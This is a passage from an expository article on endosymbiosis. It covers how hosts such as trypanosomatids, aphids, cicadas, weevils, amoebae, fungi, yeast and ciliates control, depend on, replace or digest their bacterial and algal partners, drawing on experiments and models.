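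The evidence for timing is otherwise indirect. The researchers inferred the order of events from images of more than 1,000 dead, preserved cells, and found ETP2 and ETP9 at the division site only at particular stages. This fits the idea that the host controls when it supplies them. But the bacterium's FtsZ also appears and disappears with the cell cycle, and no experiment has yet shown that supplying the host proteins early makes the bacterium divide early.

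### A wider search for host proteins

The first survey could have missed proteins that fall off when researchers isolate the bacterium. Hammond, Chmelová and colleagues (2026), in *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*, avoided isolating it. They broke the parasites open gently and spun the contents at increasing speeds, so that heavier structures settled first. They then used mass spectrometry to measure how much of each protein settled at each speed, since proteins that belong to the same structure should settle together.

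The team measured 5,323 host proteins, about half of those predicted from the host's genome, and 473 bacterial proteins, about two thirds of those predicted from the bacterium's. Of the 430 proteins that settled with the bacterium, only 11 are encoded in the host's nucleus. Four of these were already known ETPs. The team confirmed a fifth with a fluorescent label and named it ETP10, and the other six remain candidates.

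ETP9, the protein with the clearest role in dividing the bacterium, was not among the 11. It is at the division site only briefly, so in a mixed population of cells most of it is elsewhere. ETP7 and ETP8 were too scarce to locate. Such counts will therefore miss some of the most important proteins, though it seems unlikely that hundreds remain undetected.

Every ETP found so far appears to have come from the host, although Hammond and colleagues want more gene trees before ruling out bacterial origins. Only one gene is known to have moved from the bacterium to the nucleus. Its protein makes proline in the glycosomes, compartments that break down sugar, rather than returning to the bacterium. Some glycosomes lie against the bacterium, and the proline presumably passes into it.

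The host may also be able to slow the bacterium by limiting its supply of sugar. The bacterium lacks the first three enzymes for breaking down glucose and probably relies on the host's glycosomes for a partly processed sugar. The researchers inferred this exchange from where the enzymes are and did not measure it.

### Many bacteria in one host

A more distant relative, *Novymonas esmeraldas*, acquired a different bacterium, probably more recently. Each host cell holds many of these bacteria, which suggests that they do not divide in step with the host. Their genomes have also shrunk less.

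*You can go your own way* (Pendlebury, Lukeš and Hammond, 2025) describes a host protein, TMP18e, that sits in the bacterium's membrane and affects where the bacteria lie and how many there are. It is closely related to TMP18, a protein in the membrane around the host's nucleus. TMP18e differs mainly in having about 25 extra amino acids at its start, which direct it to the bacterium.

*Novymonas* and *Angomonas* took in their bacteria independently, and each seems to have adapted a protein it already had. This makes early host control look less like a rare accident, at least among trypanosomatids. But *Novymonas* has apparently not reached one bacterium per cell, and it may never do so.

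### Why would a bacterium hold back?

It is hard to explain why a bacterium would divide in step with its host before the host can control when the bacterium divides. Bacteria can usually divide faster than their hosts. If several bacteria share a cell, a variant that divides faster should displace the others, as a fast-replicating mitochondrial genome can.

Even a small difference in division time soon changes the number of bacteria per cell. Suppose a host divides every 10 hours and its bacteria every 9. Each host generation then multiplies the number of bacteria per cell by 2^(10/9)/2, or about 1.08. The number doubles every nine generations and grows about a thousandfold in 90. If the bacteria instead divide every 12.5 hours, their number per cell halves every five host generations. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* describes how slow bacteria disappear through dilution and fast ones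 eventually burst the host.

Bacteria that burst their host may still succeed by infecting new hosts. *Evolution of self-limited cell division of symbionts* (Uchiumi, Ohtsuki and Sasaki, 2019) models mathematically when bacteria would nevertheless evolve to divide more slowly.

Two traits evolve in the model, the rate at which the bacteria divide inside the host and the rate at which they die there. The host can change the death rate by digesting the bacteria or altering their food supply. Some insects kill off their bacteria once the bacteria have served their purpose. In a Japanese summary of the work, *相利共生系における共生者の分裂自粛の進化*, Uchiumi explains that the analysis uses adaptive dynamics, a method that tests whether a rare mutant with a slightly different trait would spread in a population at equilibrium.

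A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the two traits interact. Call the bacteria's division rate *b*, their death rate *d* and the host's division rate *h*. The number of bacteria per host stays constant when

*b* − *d* = *h*

If *h* is 0.7 per day, the host divides about once a day. When *d* is 0.3, bacteria with *b* = 1.0 keep pace with the host exactly. A mutant with *b* = 1.2 gains on the host by 0.2 per day and becomes ten times as numerous per host cell in about 12 days. If the host then digests bacteria faster, raising *d* to 0.5, the mutant only keeps pace, but the original bacteria fall behind by 0.2 per day and die out, leaving only the faster-dividing mutant.

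Restraint can persist only if it leaves more successful copies of the bacterium than bursting the host does. Suppose a restrained bacterium leaves one copy in each of two daughter cells, and each daughter has a 60 percent chance of surviving to divide. That gives an average of 1.2 successful copies. In the same time, a fast variant bursts its host and releases 100 bacteria, each with a 1 percent chance of settling in a new host, which gives an average of 1.0. If the bacteria help the host and raise each daughter's chance of survival to 80 percent, the average for restraint rises to 1.6. But if new hosts are easy to find and the chance of settling in one is 2 percent, bursting leaves more copies, with an average of 2.0.

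Unlike these sums, the full model lets the supply of hosts change as the bacteria spread. *Evolution of self-limited cell division of symbionts* reports that restraint evolves only if both partners benefit a great deal from living together. One likely reason the host must benefit too is that a host that gains little does better by digesting its bacteria, and heavy digestion favours fast division. Either the bacteria evolve to keep pace with the host and the partnership becomes permanent, or they become parasites that burst their hosts while the hosts evolve to digest them ever more quickly.

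A host may not always need to actively digest its bacteria. In the computer simulations in *Obligate endosymbiosis enables genome expansion during eukaryogenesis*, host and bacterium share a supply of nutrients, so more bacteria mean less food for each. The two evolved to coordinate their division, first through differences in the timing of their cell cycles and later by specializing in different nutrient conditions.

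*A. deanei* no longer fits the situation that Uchiumi and colleagues modelled. Its bacterium no longer sets its division rate alone, because a faster-growing mutant would still need ETP9 to divide. For most of the host's cycle, each cell contains only one bacterium, so it has no neighbours to outcompete. A bacterium that escaped from the host probably could not multiply, because it has lost its own division genes.

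Nobody knows whether the bacterium had already slowed its division before the host gained control of it. But ETP9, or another host protein with the same job, must have worked at least passably before the bacterium lost its last means of dividing alone. ETP9 is old enough to have been that protein, since every member of the subfamily whose genome has been searched has a version of it, and their closest known relatives without bacteria do not.

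## Insect symbionts: decay, culling and replacement

Aphids could not live on plant sap without the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives only in aphids. The partnership is about 150 million years old, probably older than the chromatophore or the nitroplast. Over that time *Buchnera* has mostly decayed, and the aphids have had to compensate. It has not become a parasite or, as far as anyone can tell, an organelle that runs on hundreds of host proteins.

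Many other insects depend on bacteria that are deteriorating in the same way. Some have taken on a second microbe to do what the first no longer can, and some have lost the original one. Grain weevils destroy most of their bacteria soon after becoming adults.

### Aphids and *Buchnera*

Aphids feed on phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar around a plant. It contains very little of the essential amino acids, which animals need to build proteins but cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes them from other amino acids that the aphid supplies. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, put the number of aphid species at about 5,000, almost all of which still carry *Buchnera*. The bacteria live in bacteriocytes, cells that the aphid embryo sets aside before the bacteria arrive, and they pass directly from mother to offspring.

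*Buchnera* is a relative of *Escherichia coli*, but its genome in the pea aphid has only 0.64 million base pairs, about a seventh as many as *E. coli* has. It has lost genes of every kind and seems to have gained none. It has kept the genes for making essential amino acids, and some *Buchnera* have extra copies of these genes on small separate pieces of DNA, which increases amino acid production.

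Enzymes in the bacteriocytes carry out some of the steps that *Buchnera* no longer can. The aphid also has some control over how much *Buchnera* makes. Bacteriocytes take in glutamine, an amino acid that supplies the bacteria with nitrogen, through a transporter. Arginine, an amino acid that *Buchnera* makes, can block this transporter, so when the aphid has plenty of arginine, less glutamine gets through.

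At least one aphid protein, RlpA4, seems to get inside *Buchnera*. Sørensen and colleagues describe experiments in which antibodies located it within the bacterium's cells. The aphid acquired the gene for RlpA4 from another bacterium, and the protein's function in *Buchnera* is unknown. Surveys have found no sign that *Buchnera* imports as many proteins as the chromatophore does, but the main survey detected only 1,940 of the 34,616 proteins predicted from the aphid's genome, so it could easily have missed other imported proteins. No working gene is known to have moved from *Buchnera* to the aphid's nucleus.

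Aphids now depend on *Buchnera* for more than food. Females that lose it to antibiotics, heat or old age have few or no offspring, even when their diet contains enough nutrients. Because *Buchnera* was always present, mutations that made aphid development rely on it did no harm and could spread. Bennett and Moran call this addiction, and point out that a host can become addicted even to a harmful bacterium if it is always present.

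### The rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran compare this kind of partnership to a rabbit hole, because a host that enters one can rarely get out. They start from Muller's ratchet, which keeps adding harmful mutations to the bacteria that aphids inherit. An aphid lineage with a failing *Buchnera* survives only if its own genes change to compensate, for instance by taking over a step that the bacterium performs badly. The bacterium's genes for that step can then decay further, which leaves the host dependent on a partner that can do even less.

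This would explain why insect endosymbionts have the smallest genomes of any cellular organisms, some with fewer than 150 genes. Disease-causing bacteria that live only in hosts have lost far fewer genes. Hosts don't evolve to keep a pathogen alive, so a pathogen that loses an essential gene usually dies out.

Useful genes can also disappear if the host doesn't need them for a while. Some aphids live in galls, swellings they cause on plants, where the sap is probably richer than usual. *Buchnera* in some of these aphids has lost the ability to make certain nutrients. Since lost genes don't come back, the aphids' descendants may be unable to live on ordinary sap again.

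*Buchnera* also tolerates heat poorly. Harmful mutations have made its proteins less stable. It compensates with GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins hold their shape, and constantly makes as much of it as *E. coli* does during extreme heat shock. *Buchnera* can therefore make little more when the temperature rises, and its numbers in an aphid fall sharply after a hot spell.

Some of the damage may come from selection within the host. For example, a hypothetical *Buchnera* mutant might make no amino acids but divide faster, so that the ratio of mutant to normal bacteria rises by half in each aphid generation. Starting from 1 percent, the mutant would be in the majority after 12 generations. But if aphids with only the mutant raise a fifth fewer daughters, their numbers relative to other aphids fall to about 1 percent of the starting level in another 20 generations, and the mutant declines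 with them.

Bennett and Moran therefore expect strict limits on selfishness, though they expect selfish mutants to keep arising and hosts to keep evolving defences. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, are less optimistic for the host. Their theory of obligate partnerships predicts that the balance usually shifts towards exploitation by the endosymbiont, especially when each host cell contains many of them, and that the result is often a stalemate. The theory should apply to *Buchnera*, which live in large numbers in each bacteriocyte. But it can't show that any particular *Buchnera* is exploiting its aphid, and *Buchnera* still makes the amino acids.

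The account of decay has better support, partly from comparisons with other animals. Earthworms inherit the bacterium *Verminephrobacter* from both parents, which lets different strains exchange DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. Certain stinkbugs inherit their bacterium only from the mother, and its genome has decayed even though it lives outside the insect's cells. Isolation from other strains therefore seems to matter more than living inside a cell.

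The claim that decay drives hosts to extinction is more speculative. A host confined to fewer plants or cooler places should have a smaller population and so be easier to wipe out. But most of these partnerships are many millions of years old, and Bennett and Moran concede that new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out.

Mitochondria and plastids also descend from isolated bacteria, but they have lasted much longer. Bennett and Moran think this is mainly because the nucleus now holds the genes that control an organelle's replication. The smallest insect endosymbionts have kept mostly genes for copying DNA and making proteins, so mutations in those genes can directly change how fast a bacterium multiplies. Most organelles have few such genes left to mutate. Female animals also seem to weed out many faulty mitochondria while their eggs develop, but it is unclear how far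 insects do the same with their bacteria.

### Cicadas and a bacterium that split

Most cicadas depend on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which make different essential amino acids. In 2014 James Van Leuven, John McCutcheon and colleagues found two kinds of *Hodgkinia*, in separate bacterial cells, inside the Chilean cicada *Tettigades undata*. Each had lost genes that the other still had, so the cicada needed both to replace the original bacterium.

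A split of this kind can happen without benefiting the cicada or the bacteria. If a gene breaks in one *Hodgkinia* cell, its neighbours can still supply the gene's product, and the broken version may become common by chance. A different gene may then break in the cells that still have the first one intact. After that, neither type is enough by itself, and the cicada must pass on both.

Piotr Łukasik, McCutcheon and colleagues later inferred that *Hodgkinia* had split at least six separate times in *Tettigades* within about 4 million years, leaving some cicadas with as many as six types. The process has gone further in *Magicicada tredecim*, a North American cicada that takes 13 years to mature. Its *Hodgkinia* genomes total at least 1.1 million base pairs, almost ten times the estimated size of the single ancestral genome, though together they presumably still do only what one bacterium used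 to do.

Getting every type into every egg is difficult for the cicada because some types are more than a hundred times as abundant as others. If a type makes up 1 percent of the *Hodgkinia* and an egg receives 300 cells at random, the chance that the egg gets none of that type is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. With 1,800 cells, the chance falls to about one in 70 million.

Matthew Campbell, McCutcheon and colleagues reported in 2018 that cicadas with more types of *Hodgkinia* put more of the bacterial cells into each egg, up to six times as many. All the eggs they examined seemed to receive the full set of types. So the mother supplies several times as many bacteria to give her young the same amino acids as before. This is probably a burden on her, but the researchers counted only the bacteria, not whether she has fewer offspring as a result.

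Some cicadas no longer have *Hodgkinia*. Yu Matsuura, Takema Fukatsu and colleagues surveyed 24 Japanese species in 2018 and found *Sulcia* in all of them, but *Hodgkinia* in only nine. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead. Hoffmann and Cooper note that the fungus is closely related to disease-causing *Ophiocordyceps* fungi. Its relatives include parasites of cicadas, and the family trees suggest that fungi replaced *Hodgkinia* more than once. The one fungal genome the team sequenced has genes for making almost all the amino acids, so the fungus can make more of them than *Hodgkinia* could.

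### Second partners and replacements

A recently acquired microbe can usually make many things that an old endosymbiont no longer can. At first, some of their functions overlap. Then one of them loses each duplicated function, and which one loses it may be a matter of chance. If each ends up with something the other lacks, the insect needs both.

This has happened in the aphid *Cinara cedri*, which houses a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, in a separate type of bacteriocyte. The *Buchnera* in this aphid has an unusually small genome and lacks several genes for making amino acids that other *Buchnera* have kept. *Serratia* now performs the functions of those genes, but its genome is shrinking too.

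In other insects, a new bacterium has replaced the old one. In a group of spittlebugs, the replacement is a relative of *Sodalis*, and it lives in a different type of cell than its predecessor did. Bennett and Moran infer that the two coexisted for a time. Replacement can also let a host move to a poorer diet. Sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, feed on xylem sap, the dilute fluid that plants draw up from their roots. Their replacement bacterium can make more nutrients than the one it displaced, which may have allowed the change of diet.

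Many of the newcomers seem to have begun as pathogens, which makes sense because a pathogen can already get into an insect's cells. *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* gives another example. A few leafhoppers may have switched from sap to more nutritious leaf tissue and lost their bacteria without replacing them.

Over millions of years, then, the bacterium is more expendable than its host, as it is in the single-celled *Euplotes*. But an individual aphid whose *Buchnera* fails has no substitute. Replacements are also rare compared with the formation of new insect species, so most lineages have had to rely on the bacteria they inherited. Some bacteria are harder to replace than others. *Sulcia* has lasted for more than 270 million years in many sap-feeding insects, including cicadas, while other microbes living alongside it have been gained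 and lost.

### Weevils that digest their bacteria

Most weevils that carry an endosymbiont have an ancient one called *Nardonella*. It has only about 200 genes and seems to serve its host only by making tyrosine, an amino acid that beetles need for their hard outer shell, or cuticle. It lacks the last enzyme for this, so it can't finish making tyrosine on its own. In the red palm weevil, researchers used antibodies to locate, inside the bacterium, two host enzymes that can carry out the missing step.

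The ancestors of the grain weevils, *Sitophilus*, replaced *Nardonella* with another bacterium, *Sodalis pierantonius*. The date is uncertain. *What can a weevil teach a fly, and reciprocally?* (Zaidman-Rémy, Vigneron and colleagues, 2018) puts the new partnership at less than 30,000 years old, whereas Sørensen and colleagues put the replacement at 20 million years ago. A recent arrival fits the evidence better, because *Sodalis* still has 4.5 million base pairs of DNA, many broken genes that it has not yet lost, and machinery for invading cells.

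The weevil tolerates *Sodalis* only inside its bacteriocytes. When researchers injected the bacterium into the insect's blood, the weevil responded with a range of antimicrobial peptides, short proteins that kill or disable bacteria. Bacteriocytes normally make only one of these peptides in quantity, coleoptericin A (ColA).

*Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts* describes how Login and colleagues investigated what ColA does in *Antimicrobial peptides keep insect endosymbionts under control* (2011). Using antibodies, the researchers found ColA inside the bacteria. They then gave *E. coli* doses of ColA too low to kill it. The cells stopped dividing but kept growing into giants, much like the long *Sodalis* cells in weevils. ColA also bound to GroEL. Since *E. coli* with a faulty GroEL gene can form similar giants, ColA probably blocks division by binding to GroEL.

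The most telling experiment used RNA interference, which destroys the RNA copies of a chosen gene, to reduce ColA in larvae. The bacteria divided again, became shorter, and spread from the bacteriocytes into other tissues. ColA therefore limits both how the bacteria multiply and where they go. *Sodalis* can still divide by itself, so the weevil has to keep suppressing its division, whereas the bacterium in *Angomonas* cannot divide properly without host proteins.

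Weevils may have used ColA to control their earlier partner, *Nardonella*, before *Sodalis* replaced it. Sørensen and colleagues suggest this because antibodies against the peptide also reacted with *Nardonella* from the red palm weevil.

The change in the adult weevil is more drastic. Over about a week, the bacteria around its gut multiply more than tenfold according to Zaidman-Rémy and colleagues, or fourfold according to Yong (2014), in *Lessons from Nature*. Then they die, and after another week none are left around the gut, although the weevil can live for six months. Biologists had known since the 1930s that the organs housing these bacteria disappear, but not why.

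Aurélien Vigneron, Abdelaziz Heddi and colleagues linked the bacteria's disappearance to the weevil's cuticle in 2014. Weevils deprived of their bacteria had thinner cuticles that were rust-coloured instead of nearly black. *Sodalis* supplies tyrosine and phenylalanine, two amino acids that are scarce in grain. The weevil turns them into DOPA, a compound that hardens and darkens the cuticle. The bacteria are most numerous while the cuticle is forming, and the weevil gets rid of them once the cuticle is finished.

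The weevil digests the bacteria in its bacteriocytes by autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own contents, including damaged mitochondria. The bacteriocytes then die by apoptosis. The weevil recovers some of the material it had put into the bacteria. Its immune system does not react, because little bacterial debris escapes into its blood.

When the researchers fed weevils DOPA, the bacteria disappeared two days early, so a build-up of DOPA seemed to be the signal for destroying them. Later measurements made this less likely, because DOPA rose while the bacteria were disappearing, not before. Later feeding experiments suggested that the weevil controls bacterial growth less well than it controls the bacteria's destruction. The bacteria multiply when the young adult eats carbohydrates, and if food then runs out, weevils with bacteria die sooner than weevils without them. On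 a normal diet, a much smaller population of bacteria was enough to produce a proper cuticle.

The weevil spares a second population of *Sodalis*, which lives in its ovaries. These bacteria get into the eggs and are close relatives of the ones that die in the gut. Yong compares the gut bacteria to worker ants, which have no offspring but help a queen who shares many of their genes. The comparison may also explain why *Sodalis* has not evolved to resist digestion. A gut bacterium that survived would still leave no descendants in the next generation of weevils unless it reached the ovaries. Any harm it did to the weevil would also leave fewer eggs carrying its relatives.

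Researchers keep laboratory strains of grain weevils that have no *Sodalis* at all, even in their ovaries. These weevils develop slowly, have fewer young and cannot fly, but they survive and reproduce, whereas nobody has managed to grow *S. pierantonius* outside a weevil. Every wild population of grain weevils has the bacterium.

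## New endosymbioses observed in the laboratory

The partnerships in grain weevils and aphids are thousands or millions of years old, and most traces of their first generations have gone. Biologists have seen a few endosymbioses begin, once by accident and several times after putting bacteria into cells. The bacteria usually harmed their hosts at first. In the fungus and yeast experiments, the bacteria lasted only as long as the experimenters favoured hosts that carried them.

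### An infection that amoebae came to need

In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected a laboratory strain of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled predator. Each amoeba contained tens of thousands of bacteria. Many amoebae died, and the survivors grew slowly. Jeon kept culturing the survivors, and by 1972 he had evidence that their descendants could no longer live without the bacteria. He later estimated that this dependence takes about 200 amoeba generations, or 18 months, to develop.

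Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, tested whether the amoebae depended on their bacteria by growing the infected strain at 26.5 °C, which rid them of the bacteria. The amoebae then died. At first, Lorch and Jeon could save them by injecting fresh bacteria, so the loss of the bacteria was a more likely cause of death than the warmth. After a longer time without bacteria, the injections no longer worked.

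They also moved nuclei between cells to find out what had failed. A nucleus from an amoeba that had lost its bacteria still worked in a normal cell's cytoplasm. But a new nucleus could not rescue the cytoplasm of such an amoeba, so the lasting damage was outside the nucleus.

The nucleus also changed, and much faster than the amoebae became dependent. In *Nuclear Lethal Effect and Nucleocytoplasmic Incompatibility Induced by Endosymbionts in Amoeba proteus*, Lorch and Jeon (1982) transplanted nuclei from uninfected amoebae into infected cells whose own nuclei they had removed. After one to ten cell divisions, many of the transplanted nuclei behaved like those of the infected strain and were lethal to amoebae of the uninfected strain they had come from. New mutations could hardly have changed so many nuclei in so few divisions, so the bacteria were probably affecting them more directly.

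Pak and Jeon (1997), in *A Symbiont-Produced Protein and Bacterial Symbiosis in Amoeba proteus*, found a possible way for the bacteria to alter the amoeba's nucleus. The bacteria release large amounts of one of their proteins into the amoeba's cytoplasm, and some of it enters the nucleus, but this does not prove that the protein alters the nucleus. In *Angomonas*, proteins are known to move the other way, from the host that encodes them into the bacterium.

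Jeon (1995), in *The Large, Free-living Amoebae*, described the process as an infection in which the bacteria eventually became necessary parts of the cell. His experiments show that the amoebae came to need the bacteria, but not that they gained anything from them. The amoebae may have become dependent without benefiting, as aphids may have with *Buchnera*.

### Bacteria injected into a fungus

Jeon's amoebae caught their infection by chance, so nobody could compare different bacteria or follow the first hours. Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) did both with the mould *Rhizopus microsporus* in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*. Some strains of this fungus carry the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* and cannot form spores without it. Other strains form spores unaided and resist infection by the bacterium. To bypass the defences of one resistant strain, the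 researchers softened its cell wall with enzymes and injected bacteria through a hollow needle less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide at the tip. They used up to 6.5 bar of pressure to push in between 1 and 30 bacteria at a time.

The researchers first tried *Escherichia coli*. It multiplied quickly and stayed in clumps, and the fungus built cross-walls around them. The sealed compartments filled with bacteria and sometimes burst, while the rest of the fungus grew normally. The researchers found no *E. coli* in the spores, although they could have detected one colonized spore in a million.

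*M. rhizoxinica* spread through the fungus without causing it to form cross-walls, and a few spores contained the bacterium. Only 6.3 percent of those spores germinated, compared with 63 percent of spores without bacteria.

The researchers then selected for the partnership by growing each new generation only from spores that contained bacteria. They had given the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so a machine could pick out these spores by their glow. They started with the spores of a single injected fungus and split them into ten lines. After seven rounds, they continued with the three best lines and a pool of the others for three more. An antibiotic in the medium stopped bacteria from growing outside the fungus, so they could persist only by vertical transmission. Bursting the host, which can benefit bacteria in the model of restrained division, did not help them spread here.

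As a measure of success, Giger and colleagues multiplied the share of spores that carried bacteria by the share of those that germinated. In the first round this gave

0.01% × 6.3% ≈ 0.0006%

or about six spores in a million. By the tenth round the average was 14 percent, and the best line reached 25.3 percent. Colonized spores now germinated about as often as uncolonized ones.

Part of this improvement may be due to an unusually low first germination rate, which came from only one injected fungus. When the researchers later injected the original bacterium into the original fungus three more times, an average of 39 percent of the colonized spores germinated, with wide variation.

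These later injections tested which partner had adapted. The evolved fungus did well even with the original bacterium, and 88 percent of its colonized spores germinated. The original fungus with the evolved bacterium reached 66 percent, but the measurements varied too much to show that the bacterium had improved. DNA sequencing also suggested that the fungus had adapted. The researchers found nine common mutations across four lines of the fungus and none in the bacteria, though they could have missed large rearrangements. They do not know what the mutations do, but they did find that spores from the evolved partnership contained fewer bacteria.

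So the host did most of the adapting in this experiment. In insects, the endosymbiont's genome usually changes faster than the host's, but the experiment ran for only ten rounds, and a fungus with many nuclei may produce useful variants quickly.

The bacteria still harmed the evolved fungus in other ways. Colonized spores germinated late, and after about a month in storage, fewer than 5 percent could germinate, whereas spores without bacteria germinated almost as well as before.

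When the researchers stopped sorting, the share of spores carrying bacteria fell below one in 100,000 within a single round in the original partnership. The evolved partnership lasted four to five rounds. Bacteria can disappear this way even if they do no harm. Suppose that a tenth of a colonized fungus's spores carry bacteria, and that all spores germinate equally well. Without sorting, colonized spores make up 10 percent of the first generation, 1 percent of the second and only one in 100,000 of the fifth. To last without sorting, the bacteria would have to get into nearly every spore or give colonized fungi an advantage.

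They might have such an advantage in nature. *M. rhizoxinica* makes a precursor of rhizoxin, a toxin that protects the fungus from amoebae and small worms, and Giger and colleagues found both the precursor and the finished toxin in all ten lines. But the dishes contained no amoebae or worms, so the toxin didn't help the fungus there.

### A bacterium that multiplies faster

The same laboratory repeated the experiment with *Ralstonia pickettii*, which mostly lives freely in soil and water. *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium reveals a shift from antagonism* (Gassler, Giger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bacterium doubled about every 1.7 hours inside the fungus, as fast as in a flask. The fungus only occasionally walled it off. In three injections, between 0.009 and 1.2 percent of the spores contained bacteria, and only 3 to 11 percent of those spores germinated.

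The researchers again kept only colonized spores, for five rounds in all three cases and for 20 rounds in one. Germination improved overall, rising sharply after the first round, falling around the tenth and recovering by the fifteenth. Germination of spores without bacteria changed in much the same way, so some of the change affected the whole fungus rather than its tolerance of bacteria. In one test after 20 rounds, 42 percent of colonized spores germinated, against 67 percent of uncolonized spores from the same line.

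The activity of the fungus's genes also moved back towards normal. After 10 rounds, 1,777 genes differed in activity from the same genes in fungi that had never received bacteria, and after 20 rounds, 868 did. Many genes that the fungus uses to strengthen its cell wall against bacteria had become less active.

Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, in which one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. That description seems too favorable, because after 20 rounds the fungus still took about 112 minutes to double in size, compared with 98 minutes without bacteria. The fungus seems to have stopped fighting the infection, and it became better at living with many bacteria. Spores that germinated in later rounds carried about twice as many bacteria as those in the second round, whereas the spores that evolved with *M. rhizoxinica* had fewer.

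### Yeast that needs bacteria by design

Another way to keep two organisms together is to make each supply something the other lacks. In *Engineering yeast endosymbionts as a step toward the evolution of mitochondria*, Mehta, Supekova and Chen (2018) started with baker's yeast whose mitochondria could not make ATP by respiration. They put *E. coli* inside the yeast and grew the yeast on a food it could not ferment, so it needed ATP from the bacteria.

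*E. coli* does not normally release ATP, so the researchers added a gene for a transport protein that lets ATP out. They also disabled the bacterium's ability to make thiamin, a vitamin it then had to get from the yeast. They gave it proteins resembling those that control how membranes merge in eukaryotic cells, which probably kept the yeast from digesting it.

The combination lasted for more than 40 doublings. The bacteria must have reproduced inside the yeast, because otherwise 40 doublings would have diluted them about a trillionfold (2⁴⁰) and almost every yeast cell would have lost them. In a follow-up, *Toward a Synthetic Yeast Endosymbiont with a Minimal Genome*, Mehta, Ko and colleagues (2019) began deleting *E. coli* genes to imitate the losses that the ancestor of mitochondria went through.

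Later work replaced *E. coli* with a cyanobacterium. In *Engineering artificial photosynthetic life-forms through endosymbiosis*, the yeast depended on the cyanobacterium for ATP, and the cyanobacterium depended on the yeast for methionine, an amino acid. According to Refractor, this pair lasted at least 15 to 20 generations. *Introducing carbon assimilation in yeasts using photosynthetic directed endosymbiosis* explains that the cyanobacterium's ATP transporter came from a bacterium that lives in amoebae, and that the proteins that protect it from digestion came from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which causes disease in people. The first cyanobacterium was not designed to feed the yeast any of the carbon it captured, and the researchers aimed to change this in the later study.

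Whether any of these systems counts as a stable endosymbiosis depends on the standard used. Mehta and colleagues call their system stable, but Giger and colleagues write that attempts to put *E. coli* or cyanobacteria in yeast have not produced stable endosymbiosis under strict selection. Forty doublings show that the bacteria reproduce but are far too few to establish that the partnership would last.

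The yeast's dependence on the bacteria also results from the experimental conditions, since yeast of this kind can make ATP by fermentation when given glucose. These experiments show that a bacterium needs only a few proteins from other organisms to supply a cell with ATP from inside. They cannot show how likely such a combination is to arise naturally, because the researchers supplied the proteins and created the conditions in which the yeast needed the bacteria.

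### Algae that help only when oxygen is scarce

Outside the laboratory, selection has to come from the environment. The single-celled *Tetrahymena utriculariae* carries green algae and lives in the water-filled, low-oxygen traps of a carnivorous plant. It passes the algae on when it divides but gradually loses them if it has plenty of oxygen and food. Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis between Tetrahymena utriculariae and Micractinium*, therefore treat the partnership as young.

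Researchers grew *T. utriculariae* with and without algae in airtight vials for up to 70 days. Only cells that had both algae and light multiplied well, presumably because the algae supplied oxygen. When oxygen was plentiful, cells without algae grew faster than cells with them, even in the light. The same algae can therefore help or harm the host, depending on how much oxygen its surroundings contain.

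The harm may come from the algae taking food from their host. They contain less chlorophyll inside the host than when they live alone, and their photosynthesis genes are less active. But the researchers did not trace any nutrients from host to alga.

They also suggest that the host's mitochondria limit the number of algae by burning fatty acids that the algae could otherwise use. When the researchers blocked this process with a drug, the number of algae per cell rose. If they are right, an endosymbiont absorbed long ago now helps to restrain a new one. However, the drug also slowed the host's growth. Algae will build up in a host that divides more slowly even if they are growing no faster themselves, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

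### A host that digests its algae

*Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled relative of *Tetrahymena*, has a more settled partnership with green algae. Each cell holds several hundred algae in separate membrane compartments and receives sugar and oxygen from them. In the comparisons that Kamal and colleagues cite, *P. bursaria* did worse without its algae under every condition tested. The host can still reduce the number of algae by merging their compartments with its own digestive machinery, and it adjusts the number to the amount of light.

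The host seems to use sugars from the algae's walls as a signal to control its algae. Jenkins, Kilias and colleagues (2024), in *Immune-like glycan-sensing and horizontally-acquired glycan-processing orchestrate host control in a microbial endosymbiosis*, studied a host protein that is related to a human immune protein and binds fragments of chitin, a tough material in those walls. They used a drug to make the host start destroying its algae and RNA interference to disturb the gene for this protein. The algae's fluorescence, a rough measure of how many were left, fell 14 percent lower than in controls. Disturbing the gene also changed the activity of eight genes for enzymes that process sugars, two of which the host's ancestors had acquired from bacteria or archaea.

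The effect on the algae is less certain than the effect on the other genes. More than half of the variation in fluorescence was unexplained, and Jenkins and colleagues treat those results only as trends. The gene's RNA should also have fallen, but measured levels rose 2.5-fold in cultures without the drug. The protein probably helps control the algae, but it is hard to say whether it promotes or inhibits their destruction.

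Even so, *P. bursaria* can live without its algae. Researchers can keep the two alive separately and reunite them by mixing, according to *Differences in infectivity between endosymbiotic Chlorella variabilis cultivated outside host Paramecium bursaria*, a study that used algae that had spent 50 years outside a host. Jeon's amoebae became unable to live without their bacteria within about 18 months. How long two organisms have lived together is therefore a poor guide to whether they could still live apart.

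## Organelle genes that still spread at the host's expense

Mitochondria and plastids can no longer live outside their hosts, but the few genes they have kept can still spread while harming the plant, animal or fungus that carries them. Biologists call such an organelle genome "selfish" because of this effect, without implying that it has a motive.

Organelle genes can spread at the host's expense because most species inherit their organelles from only one parent, usually the mother, and because some of a cell's many copies of organelle DNA can replicate more often than others. A cell normally copies each nuclear chromosome only once per division.

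### Mitochondrial genes that abolish pollen

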